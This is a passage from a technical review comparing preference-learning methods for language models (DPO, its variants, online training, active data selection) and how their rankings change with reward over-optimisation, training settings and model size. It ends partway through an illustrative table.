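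The quality of the answers in the training data mattered surprisingly little. Tang and colleagues trained an offline policy on pairs in which the finished online policy had written both answers. These answers were much better than those of the SFT model it started from, but the offline policy improved only slightly on that model. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked far better, presumably because they were close enough to the policy's own output for the early updates to help.

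The same experiments cast doubt on using classification accuracy as a substitute for evaluating a policy's answers. A policy can be used as a classifier by choosing whichever of two answers has the higher log-ratio. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, and online policies slightly under 50%, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. A researcher who compared algorithms by their accuracy on held-out preferences could easily choose the wrong one.

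The finding about order has exceptions. On Chatbot Arena, shuffled online data brought the offline policy close to the online one. The same happened more generally when the team replaced IPO with supervised training on the winner of each pair. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for some losses and datasets than for others. The team did not use state-of-the-art models or human judges. They also drew their evaluation prompts from the training set, so the experiments don't measure how well either policy handles new prompts.

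In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) question whether fresh answers are valuable in themselves. The reward model that labels those answers learned about people's preferences only from the original comparisons, so sampling adds no information. They prove that online and offline training have the same solution if optimisation is exact and the policy and reward model can represent the same set of rewards. But when they ran DPO both ways on TL;DR with the same starting model, settings and number of updates, online DPO won by 10 to 12 points at every dataset size they tried.

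One proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this account, a reward model can learn a simple standard from limited data, and online training then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple standards. Offline DPO has to learn the harder skill of writing directly from the comparisons. In an experiment that supports this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

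The explanation predicts that online training will lose its advantage when judging an output is as hard as writing it. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, and an extra round of online DPO improved the win rate by only about 1 point. In the other, summaries were scored by their overlap with the poster's own summary, which a reward model cannot calculate without knowing what the poster wrote. Online DPO did not improve this score, but another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy could still improve.

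These two experiments are the most direct evidence that changing the task can remove the difference between a better and a worse method, because the models and the optimiser stayed the same. They are weaker evidence about the cause. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the coverage argument also predicts the two-word result. The overlap test favours Swamy and colleagues' explanation, since scoring by overlap doesn't reduce the number of possible summaries.

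### Training past the peak

Over-optimisation can reverse a ranking even when both methods learn from the same data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

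$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the penalty weight from earlier. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how much the proxy's errors lower it later. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

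In an invented example, method A has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and method B has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. At a KL divergence of 1, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.8. At a KL divergence of 16, A has passed its peak and scores 1.2, while B scores 2.1. A would therefore rank higher after a short, cautious training run and B after a long one, even with no error in either experiment.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less, and the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The explicit KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, and had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings, but it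 is evidence against treating the penalty as a general fix for a faulty reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO is prone to over-optimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL penalty. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models often did best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Adding Park and colleagues' length penalty did not remove the decline.

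IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC at the same setting, and its 6.9-billion-parameter version showed little or no over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter models started to decline almost at once under all three methods. Policy size probably matters more here than it did for Gao and colleagues because under DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model.

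Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the decline is better established than its exact shape. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different kinds of optimisation. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ sampling did for the same improvement, and some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting quality. This is a problem for the sentiment test's comparisons at equal KL.

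The early laws left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. They derive this from a simplified model in which the rewards of different answers are independent, and they tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm did about as well. Returns diminish quickly: multiplying the data by 500 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

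Taken literally, the theory implies that TL;DR's roughly 65,000 comparisons can support a KL divergence of at most about 12. Song and colleagues' DPO models reached 45 and 69. These figures are only loosely comparable, because Aouad and colleagues tested the theory only by selecting and reweighting sampled answers and left policy training to future work. Still, they suggest that ordinary DPO runs on TL;DR reach a much higher KL divergence than their data can support.

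### Why the small tests may be forgiving

These failures should be rarer in the original tests because the answers are short, the sentiment test rewards a single attribute, its true reward is known, and the starting model already writes reasonable answers. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Online DPO's usual lead nearly vanished on two-word summaries, which directly supports an effect of answer length. But ordinary TL;DR summaries are also short, and online DPO had a clear lead on them, so shortness seems to help offline methods only in extreme cases. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to widen on tasks that need long-range planning, such as multi-turn conversation, but they did not test this.

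None of these experiments varied the number of attributes, so the idea that a single attribute helps is an inference. If cheerful wording is all that counts, the model can learn something about a third film-review continuation from a comparison between two others, so its guesses about unseen answers should be good. Simple rewards may not always favour offline methods, though, because in the overlap test the online advantage disappeared when the reward became harder to learn.

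When the true reward is known, PPO can train on it directly instead of on a faulty proxy, which removes one cause of over-optimisation. This should help PPO more than DPO, so it cannot be why DPO won the sentiment test in 2023.

The best-supported explanation is how close the starting model is to the preference data. The sentiment test's pairs come from the SFT model, so they begin close to the policy's own output. Tang and colleagues found that offline training works best on such pairs, and Xu and colleagues got better safety results when they brought the model closer to its data. According to Tang and colleagues, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) similarly found no clear gain from online training when the answers that the reward model rates highest already lie within the range of the offline data. Other models, by contrast, wrote the replies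 in HH. That may be why HH separated good algorithms better than TL;DR in Spangher and colleagues' comparison, but that comparison did not vary the source of the answers.

Xu and colleagues did not measure coverage on programming problems, so the claim that poor coverage caused DPO's failures there is also an inference. A correct program is long, and one wrong line can break it, so good answers are probably rare in any fixed dataset. But difficulty alone does not predict the size of the gap. Chatbot Arena has the most varied prompts of Tang and colleagues' four datasets, yet online training's peak lead was smaller there than on TL;DR or the helpful part of HH.

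## Did later improvements on DPO hold up under equal conditions?

Researchers have proposed dozens of new losses to fix offline DPO's weaknesses, usually in papers reporting that the new loss beats DPO. But each paper used its own base model, data and settings, so a new method's lead may come from those choices rather than the loss. Two later studies compared many of these losses under common conditions, and their results conflict for some of the best-known ones.

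### What the variants change

DPO's loss for one pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios, $h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$, grows. IPO gives the gap a target instead:

$$\Big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, and overshooting it costs as much as falling short by the same amount.

KTO does without pairs. It needs only answers marked as good or bad, and it compares each one with a shared baseline $z$, which estimates how far the policy has drifted from the reference model on average:

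$$-\lambda_w\, \sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(y_w) - z\big) - \lambda_l\, \sigma\big(z - \beta h_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

The weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set how much good and bad answers count, and the two answers can belong to different prompts.

SimPO drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,|y|$, so that length alone matters less, and asks the winner to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

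$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,] - \gamma\big)$$

ORPO has no reference model either, and combines supervised training with preference learning. With $p$ as the (geometric) average probability per token of an answer, its loss is

$$-\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)$$

The first term is supervised training on the winner, and the second raises the winner's odds relative to the loser's.

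Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) reported in *SimPO* that their method beat DPO with all four starting models, by 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on ArenaHard. The lead depended on averaging over tokens. Without that step, SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score with one Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. The team also tuned the competing methods, but IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models.

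### Twenty losses on school mathematics

Xiaoyi Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared DPO with 19 alternatives on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The methods trained the model on pairs of its own solutions to GSM8K's training problems, and were scored by the share of 1,319 test problems it then answered correctly. No people labelled the pairs, so the experiment measures how well the losses teach correct mathematics and is only indirect evidence about human preference.

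Each loss got five runs with different random seeds. Nineteen comparisons with DPO give luck nineteen chances to produce a winner, so Li divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. These are the most relevant results:

| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K (± standard deviation) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% ± 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% ± 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
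| IPO | 52.4% ± 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% ± 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% ± 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% ± 5.1 | -8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% ± 2.1 | -11.5 | below 0.0001 |

None of the 19 proposed improvements was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO and that changing the loss function gains about 1 point.

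The experiment is too small to support the second conclusion. The paper says that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. But if accuracy varies between seeds about as much as DPO's did, a method that is truly 4 points better would pass the corrected threshold only about one time in five. The true gain would have to be about 7.5 points to pass 80% of the time. ORPO's lead has an uncorrected 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, so the data are compatible with a gain that most developers would want. (Some of that lead may come from ORPO's supervised term, since supervised training alone on GSM8K's worked solutions reached 54.4% in the same study.)

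There is also evidence that the losses differ from one another. The average scores of the eighteen methods other than AlphaPO and SimPO have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the methods were equally good, variation between seeds would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.1. It is therefore much safer to conclude that no variant is proven better than DPO than to conclude that all the variants are the same.

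Both calculations rely on the variation between seeds, which is hard to trust because of a software fault. The component that shuffles the training data used the same seed every time, regardless of the run's assigned seed. In the study's main comparison, three DPO runs that should have differed all scored exactly 51.18%. For twelve of the twenty losses, all five seeds finished training with the same loss value, yet their accuracies varied, and it is unclear why. If the order of the data never changed, the reported standard deviations leave out one source of noise, and the differences between the losses look more certain than they are.

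Li found the fault, fixed it and retrained five methods with three seeds each. Their order did not change. Supervised training scored 54.4%, IPO 52.2%, KTO 51.2%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. IPO's worst run (52.0%) beat DPO's best (49.6%), which suggests that IPO may have a real, modest advantage over DPO on this test, though three runs of each are not many.

### Why SimPO did so badly

SimPO's last place probably reflects its settings more than its loss. According to the study's text, each variant ran with its published defaults, but the table of settings lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. When Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tuned SimPO's $\beta$ in *Pre-DPO*, they tried only 2.0 and 2.5.

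Li's choice was unusual because it made the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ so large. SimPO's bracket reaches zero when the winner's average log-probability per token exceeds the loser's by this ratio. The recommended settings put the ratio between 0.2 and 0.75, so the winner's tokens have to be about 1.2 to 2.1 times as probable as the loser's, on average. Li's settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ give a ratio of 5, so the winner's tokens have to be $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable. Hardly any pair can satisfy that, so the loss keeps training the model to widen the gap on pairs it already ranks correctly.

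*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ affects SimPO. Pythia-2.8B was trained on pairs whose two answers had similar rewards, with $\beta$ fixed at 2. The model won 3.2% of comparisons with $\gamma = 6$ (a ratio of 3) and 49.5% with $\gamma = 1$ (a ratio of 0.5). On pairs with very different rewards and $\beta = 10$, the same change in $\gamma$ made almost no difference, so the right setting depends on the data. The paper uses this sensitivity to argue for another DPO variant, which it reports is better than the existing ones.

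A bad setting may not be the whole explanation, because SimPO, with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$, scored highest of the methods Li tested on a 7-billion-parameter model. SimPO's advantage also seems to depend on the starting model. Pan and colleagues tuned both methods carefully and found that SimPO beat DPO by 10 points on AlpacaEval when they started from Qwen2.5-7B's base model and gave it supervised training first, but trailed by half a point when they started from the ready-made Instruct version. They suggest that answer length explains the difference. For the Instruct models, they built the preference pairs from the model's own answers, which differed less in length, so SimPO's averaging over tokens had less to correct. Li also used an Instruct model and its own answers, so even a well-tuned SimPO might not have beaten DPO there.

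### From GSM8K to MATH

Li also tested five of the trained models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition-level problems. SGRPO in the table is a form of GRPO and is therefore an online method.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% |
| Supervised training | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% |
| Best minus worst | 19.3 points | 0.54 points |

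The spread shrank by a factor of 36, and the rank correlation between the two columns is zero. SimPO rose from last place to second, but the MATH scores are too close to rank, since the standard error of a score on 5,000 problems is about 0.6 points.

Li interprets the results to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task a model trained on. That fits the data, but the experiment doesn't show that algorithms stop mattering when problems get harder. The models trained only on GSM8K, and if that training barely affected their ability to solve MATH problems, their MATH scores would differ little whichever algorithm was used. Results on three general tests of knowledge and common sense support this explanation, since all the trained models averaged within 0.3 points of the untrained one. Testing whether the ranking carries over to harder mathematics would require training models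 with each method on harder mathematics. The 2023 experiment on news articles had the same limitation.

### Tuning each method separately

Giving every method the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair, because $\beta$ has a different effect in each loss. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight offline methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best $\beta$ was 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO. On mathematics with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, SimPO did best at $\beta = 20$, the highest value they tried and 200 times Li's setting. In most experiments, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and three or four learning rates for each method.

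They also equalised the stages of training. ORPO and a similar method called ASFT normally do supervised training and preference learning at once, while DPO starts from a model that has already finished supervised training. The team removed the supervised term from both losses and put a separate supervised stage first. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B and the UltraFeedback data:

| | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | ArenaHard |
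|---|---|---|
| ORPO, single stage | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| ORPO, after separate SFT | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| ASFT, single stage | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| ASFT, after separate SFT | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| DPO, after SFT | 23.4% | 17.5% |

DPO performs far better than the original ORPO. When both use the same training stages, their results are close, and each leads on one benchmark. Most of the apparent difference between the losses therefore came from the training procedure.

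Tuning had an even larger effect on TL;DR. ORPO and ASFT originally had no $\beta$, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Adding an adjustable $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. The eight tuned methods differ by only 5.4 points, about an eighth of that gain.

### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

One design choice did make a consistent difference. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, whose losses depend only on the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. ASFT, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero are pointwise methods, which push the winner's score up and the loser's down separately. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard and the pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%. If the grouping were irrelevant, the probability that all four pairwise methods would outscore all four pointwise ones would be 1 in 70 (0.014),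 because there are 70 ways to choose four methods from eight.

That alone is not overwhelming evidence, especially if the researchers noticed the pattern before testing it. But pairwise methods also beat all the pointwise ones on Mistral 7B, and they did consistently better on mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Whether a loss scores answers using a reference model or odds made no consistent difference.

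Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by a model's limited capacity. Some prompts get high scores for all their answers and others get low ones. Training with a pointwise loss uses capacity to change these overall levels, even when the model already ranks the two answers correctly. A pairwise loss doesn't depend on the levels, so more capacity is available for pairs that are still in the wrong order. The team expect a gap only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because on an easy task the model can both adjust the levels and rank the answers, and on a very hard one it can't do the harder of the two under either loss.

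With a 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups of losses showed no clear difference on TL;DR and mixed results on harder data. The difference became clear only when the data was harder and the model was larger. The TL;DR test therefore did not detect the one feature of these losses that reliably affected results elsewhere.

Li's results at 1.5 billion parameters show no pairwise advantage either. Cal-DPO scored 2.4 points above DPO, and a form of APO scored 1.7 points below it. The capacity explanation predicts this for a small model, but the support is weak because Cal-DPO's training loss ended between 10 and 45, a sign that training had gone wrong. Its good score on GSM8K may therefore have little to do with how well it learned from the pairs.

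Both studies support the conclusion that no new loss has been shown to beat DPO reliably. SimPO came last in Li's comparison but first on ArenaHard in Gorbatovski and colleagues', with both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral 7B. The second result is more informative about the loss itself because Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned it. They also conclude that tuned methods do about as well as DPO or worse, but some pairwise methods differed considerably from each other. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on ArenaHard and IPO 15.9%, although IPO did best there on AlpacaEval. A developer can reasonably start with DPO, but another pairwise loss might do better on a particular task.

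### Choosing which answers to compare

Other researchers kept DPO's loss and tried to choose better data for it. Labels are expensive, so picking the most informative comparisons, an approach called active learning, could save money. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) found that this worked on two of the three original tests: film reviews, with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, and TL;DR, with an 805-million-parameter Pythia model. They did not use the third test, HH.

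At each step, the policy writes two answers to each of a few thousand prompts. The algorithm computes DPO's implicit reward, $\beta h_\theta(y)$, for every answer and selects the 128 pairs with the largest gap between the two. These are the pairs on which the policy is most certain which answer is better. If it is certain and wrong, the label corrects a large error. GPT-4 labels the selected pairs, and DPO training starts again from the original model with all the labels collected so far. The win rates are averages over nine seeds, with GPT-4 as the judge:

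| Labels | Sentiment, random | Sentiment, active | TL;DR, random | TL;DR, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 51% | 52% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% | 56% | 60% |
| 768 | 88% | 90% | not tested | not tested |

The standard errors are about 1 point or less, so several of these gains are too large to be luck.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the method on newer models in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, and the gains did not carry over. They used four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with data from UltraFeedback and the harmless and helpful parts of HH. In each experiment, the same judge labeled the training pairs and scored the result. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.

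Active choice had the higher average win rate in 10 of 27 comparisons and random choice in 17. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random choice won all six comparisons by 3 to 19 points. Each cycle of labelling and training also took 181 seconds with active choice, against 9 seconds with random choice. Even if active choice gave a small gain, the extra time would be hard to justify unless labels were very expensive.

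### High win rates from damaged models

Oh and colleagues also measured how training changed the models' average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On the harmlessness data, some models with high win rates had lost much of their general ability:

| Model and judge | Random: win rate | Random: change in accuracy | Active: win rate | Active: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, DeBERTa | 74% | -11.5 | 97% | -0.9 |
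| Gemma 2B, DeBERTa | 79% | -12.4 | 97% | -0.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, DeBERTa | 98% | -5.3 | 97% | -2.1 |
| Gemma 2B, Beaver | 55% | -9.6 | 76% | +0.1 |

The two double-digit losses under DeBERTa are the largest, but each is an average over only three seeds. The reported standard deviations imply that two of the three Llama runs won more than 90% of comparisons and the other won about 29%. For Gemma, the outlying run won about 42%. If the runs with low win rates also lost the most accuracy, these averages don't show that any single model had both a high win rate and a severe loss.

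Two other results show the problem more clearly. Qwen3's win rate and its loss of 5 points were both fairly stable across seeds. In one Gemma run with Beaver, a reward model built for safety, the answers kept getting shorter until all 16 in a sample were empty. The win rate was still above 70%, so reporting only the win rate would have made this run look like a success. A judge that rewards harmlessness may prefer an empty answer to a real one because an empty answer is harmless.

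The table's best evidence for active choice comes from Gemma, which kept its general ability under both judges when the algorithm chose the pairs but lost about 10 points on average when the choice was random. Oh and colleagues suggest that active choice can prevent occasional collapses in fragile models, although it doesn't make training more efficient. Even this benefit is uncertain, because when they trained Llama on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa as judge, accuracy fell by 9.4 points on average with active choice and rose by 1.1 with random choice. Collapses seem to occur in a few runs under either method, and three seeds are too few to show which method has more of them.

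It isn't clear what caused the reversal. The task, the models and the amount of data all changed. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels, while Oh and colleagues drew on datasets of 10,000 examples. On film reviews, the benefit of active choice had already fallen from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768, though on TL;DR it grew with more labels. Oh and colleagues also used a different selection rule, which first kept the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable. Muldrew and colleagues had tried this step and found no consistent benefit. Testing the newer models on film reviews and TL;DR would show whether the tests or the models made the difference, but nobody has done this.

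A better selection rule might also restore the advantage. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that choosing examples by simple measures of uncertainty tends to produce redundant ones. Its method also selects for variety among prompts, and needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences. But that result applies to models that predict preferences, and Oh and colleagues did not test any rule based on variety when training a policy.

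## Do rankings change with model size, and what is known about the largest models?

The original tests used models with 0.8 to 6 billion parameters. To learn whether their rankings hold for larger models, researchers can train several sizes of one model family with the same methods and data. If the ranking changes, size is the likely cause as long as nothing else changed, but in practice other factors usually changed too.

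### Early signs in the HH data

The first evidence concerned the side effects of training. HH training made small models worse at standard language benchmarks and large ones better. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, when they applied HH training, which contained almost no code, to models with extra training on Python. They left out the 3-billion-parameter code model because its training was unstable.

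But size may not be the cause. Models with 52 billion parameters wrote most of the answers in the HH data, so the data resembled the large models' output much more than the small models' output. Bai and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, and later work on coverage makes it more plausible, since preference learning tends to work better on answers close to what the policy would write. The 2023 dialogue test has the same mismatch, because it trains a 2.8-billion-parameter model on those answers.

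Bai and colleagues also found that larger preference models were less sensitive to the training setup. When they multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared methods at different model sizes in *KTO*, the paper that introduced the loss of that name. They trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7 to 30 billion) on a mixture of HH and two other preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers that supervised training would have used as targets.

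In a first experiment with four methods, including DPO, preference training gave practically no gain over supervised training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Differences between the methods were statistically significant only in models of 13 billion parameters or more. One of the four was a crude offline version of PPO that replaced the reward model with fixed rewards of +1 for every winning answer and -1 for every losing one. It did as well as DPO on every model except Llama 30B, where it did significantly worse, so a group that tested only the smaller models would have found no reason to prefer DPO.

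Without a supervised stage first, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before the difference appears. But the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and the smallest Llama model has 7 billion, so parameter count alone can't explain the pattern. The two families also differ in training data and design.

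KTO's advantage on Llama also disappeared when supervised training came first, as it usually does. KTO and DPO were then competitive with each other at every size. Without supervised training, the DPO models wrote much longer answers and tended to ramble and invent entire conversations. KTO's lead may therefore mostly reflect how poorly DPO works without a supervised stage. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for every method and later found that KTO works best at a rate two to ten times higher, so a better-tuned KTO might have had a larger lead.

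### SimPO goes from last place to first

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which compared twenty losses on school mathematics, also tests the effect of model size more directly. Li trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. As before, no humans labelled the preference pairs.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
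| Supervised training | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not tested | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5% | 58.0% | not tested | not tested |

SimPO ranks last among the offline methods at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. Supervised training falls from first at 1.5 billion to last at 7 billion. The rank correlation between the 1.5 billion and 7 billion results is -0.9 for the five methods tested at both sizes. Two random orderings of five methods would disagree at least this strongly about 4% of the time. Li concludes that rankings at 3 billion parameters or below do not predict behaviour at 7 billion, and advises developers to test methods at the size they intend to use.

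SGRPO, the online method, also moved in the ranking, from slightly below DPO at 0.5 billion parameters to 9 points above it at 1.5 billion. Li's explanation is that online training needs a model that already solves enough problems to have successes to learn from. This fits the programming results, where PPO improved on supervised training only at 13 billion parameters and above. Li did not run SGRPO on the two larger models because each run needs two GPUs, so it isn't known whether its lead would hold at those sizes.

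Supervised training on GSM8K's worked solutions added 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters but less than 1 at 7 billion, possibly because the larger model already solved 76% of the problems and had little to gain from imitating the solutions. SimPO's rise is more surprising, especially because its unusual settings were the same at every size.

### What else changed at 7 billion parameters

Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models by a cheaper method than the smaller ones. Full training adjusts every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

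$$W' = W + 2BA$$

Here $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, and the factor of 2 comes from Li's settings. If $W$ is 4,000 by 4,000, the correction has 128,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. This saves a lot of memory but restricts how the model can change, and the restriction might suit some losses better than others.

To check this, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways:

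| Accuracy on GSM8K, 3B | Full training | Low-rank training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| DPO | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| SimPO | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The differences are small, and Li infers that model size caused the inversion. The paper calls this a two-by-two design, with two sizes and two kinds of training, but it doesn't include full training at 7 billion parameters because the hardware couldn't handle it. Low-rank training could make little difference at 3 billion and still matter at 7 billion, so the inversion might disappear under full training.

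The 3-billion-parameter results also match suspiciously well. In the original runs, before Li fixed the data-shuffling fault, supervised training scored 18.04% (238 of 1,319 problems) under both training procedures, and SimPO scored 6.90% (91 problems) under both. Different procedures would seldom agree so exactly, so either this is a coincidence or the runs differed less than Li intended.

Because of the same fault, Li's two seeds at 7 billion parameters gave identical scores, so they do not measure random variation. Li later repeated runs with proper shuffling at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. At 3 billion, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%, about 4 points apart. SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points at 7 billion, and the limited number of test problems alone could produce a gap of that size.

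### Right answers in the wrong format

The 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% before training, far below the 31.2% of a model half its size. The main results use strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it is in the prescribed format. With lenient scoring, which also accepts other formats, the same model scored 62.9%, so its low strict score mostly reflects formatting rather than an inability to do school mathematics.

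| Accuracy with lenient scoring | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not given | 62.9% | not given |
| Supervised training | 55.6% | 44.3% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.3% | not tested | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | not given | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 43.1% | 40.6% | 81.0% |

(The scores at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters come from the runs before Li fixed the shuffling.)

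At 3 billion parameters, whether training appears to help depends on the scoring. Supervised training and DPO raised strict accuracy by several points, but under lenient scoring, both of those models and the SimPO model scored 19 to 22 points below the untrained one. The supervised and DPO models wrote more answers in the right format but got fewer right, and the SimPO model did not improve on either.

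At 7 billion parameters, lenient scoring moves SimPO from first place to fourth and puts DPO first. It also raises the rank correlation between the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter results from -0.9 to -0.3. For the four preference-learning methods alone, the correlation rises from -0.8 to 0.4, and SimPO ranks last among them at both sizes under lenient scoring. These correlations are based on very few methods, but the change is large enough to show that SimPO's rise in rank from the smaller size to the larger depends on how answers are scored.

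Li acknowledges that format contributes to the inversion and credits SimPO with unusually well-formatted answers at 7 billion parameters. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its lenient one. This can happen because the usual lenient scorer for GSM8K takes the last number in the text, so a model that writes the correct answer in the right format and then continues with other numbers passes the strict test and fails the lenient one. SimPO's "format advantage" may therefore include a tendency to keep writing after the answer.

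The decline of supervised training is a more robust result, because the method falls from first at 1.5 billion parameters to last at 7 billion under both kinds of scoring. DPO also rises in rank under both. A developer can't infer from these changes how the methods would rank on human preferences, but the changes do make it risky to extrapolate from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Settings that work at one size and fail at another

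Li used one learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for every method at every size. If the best learning rate depends on size, a fixed one can reverse the ranking of two methods even when the same method is better throughout. Here is an invented example:

| Win rate (invented) | Higher learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
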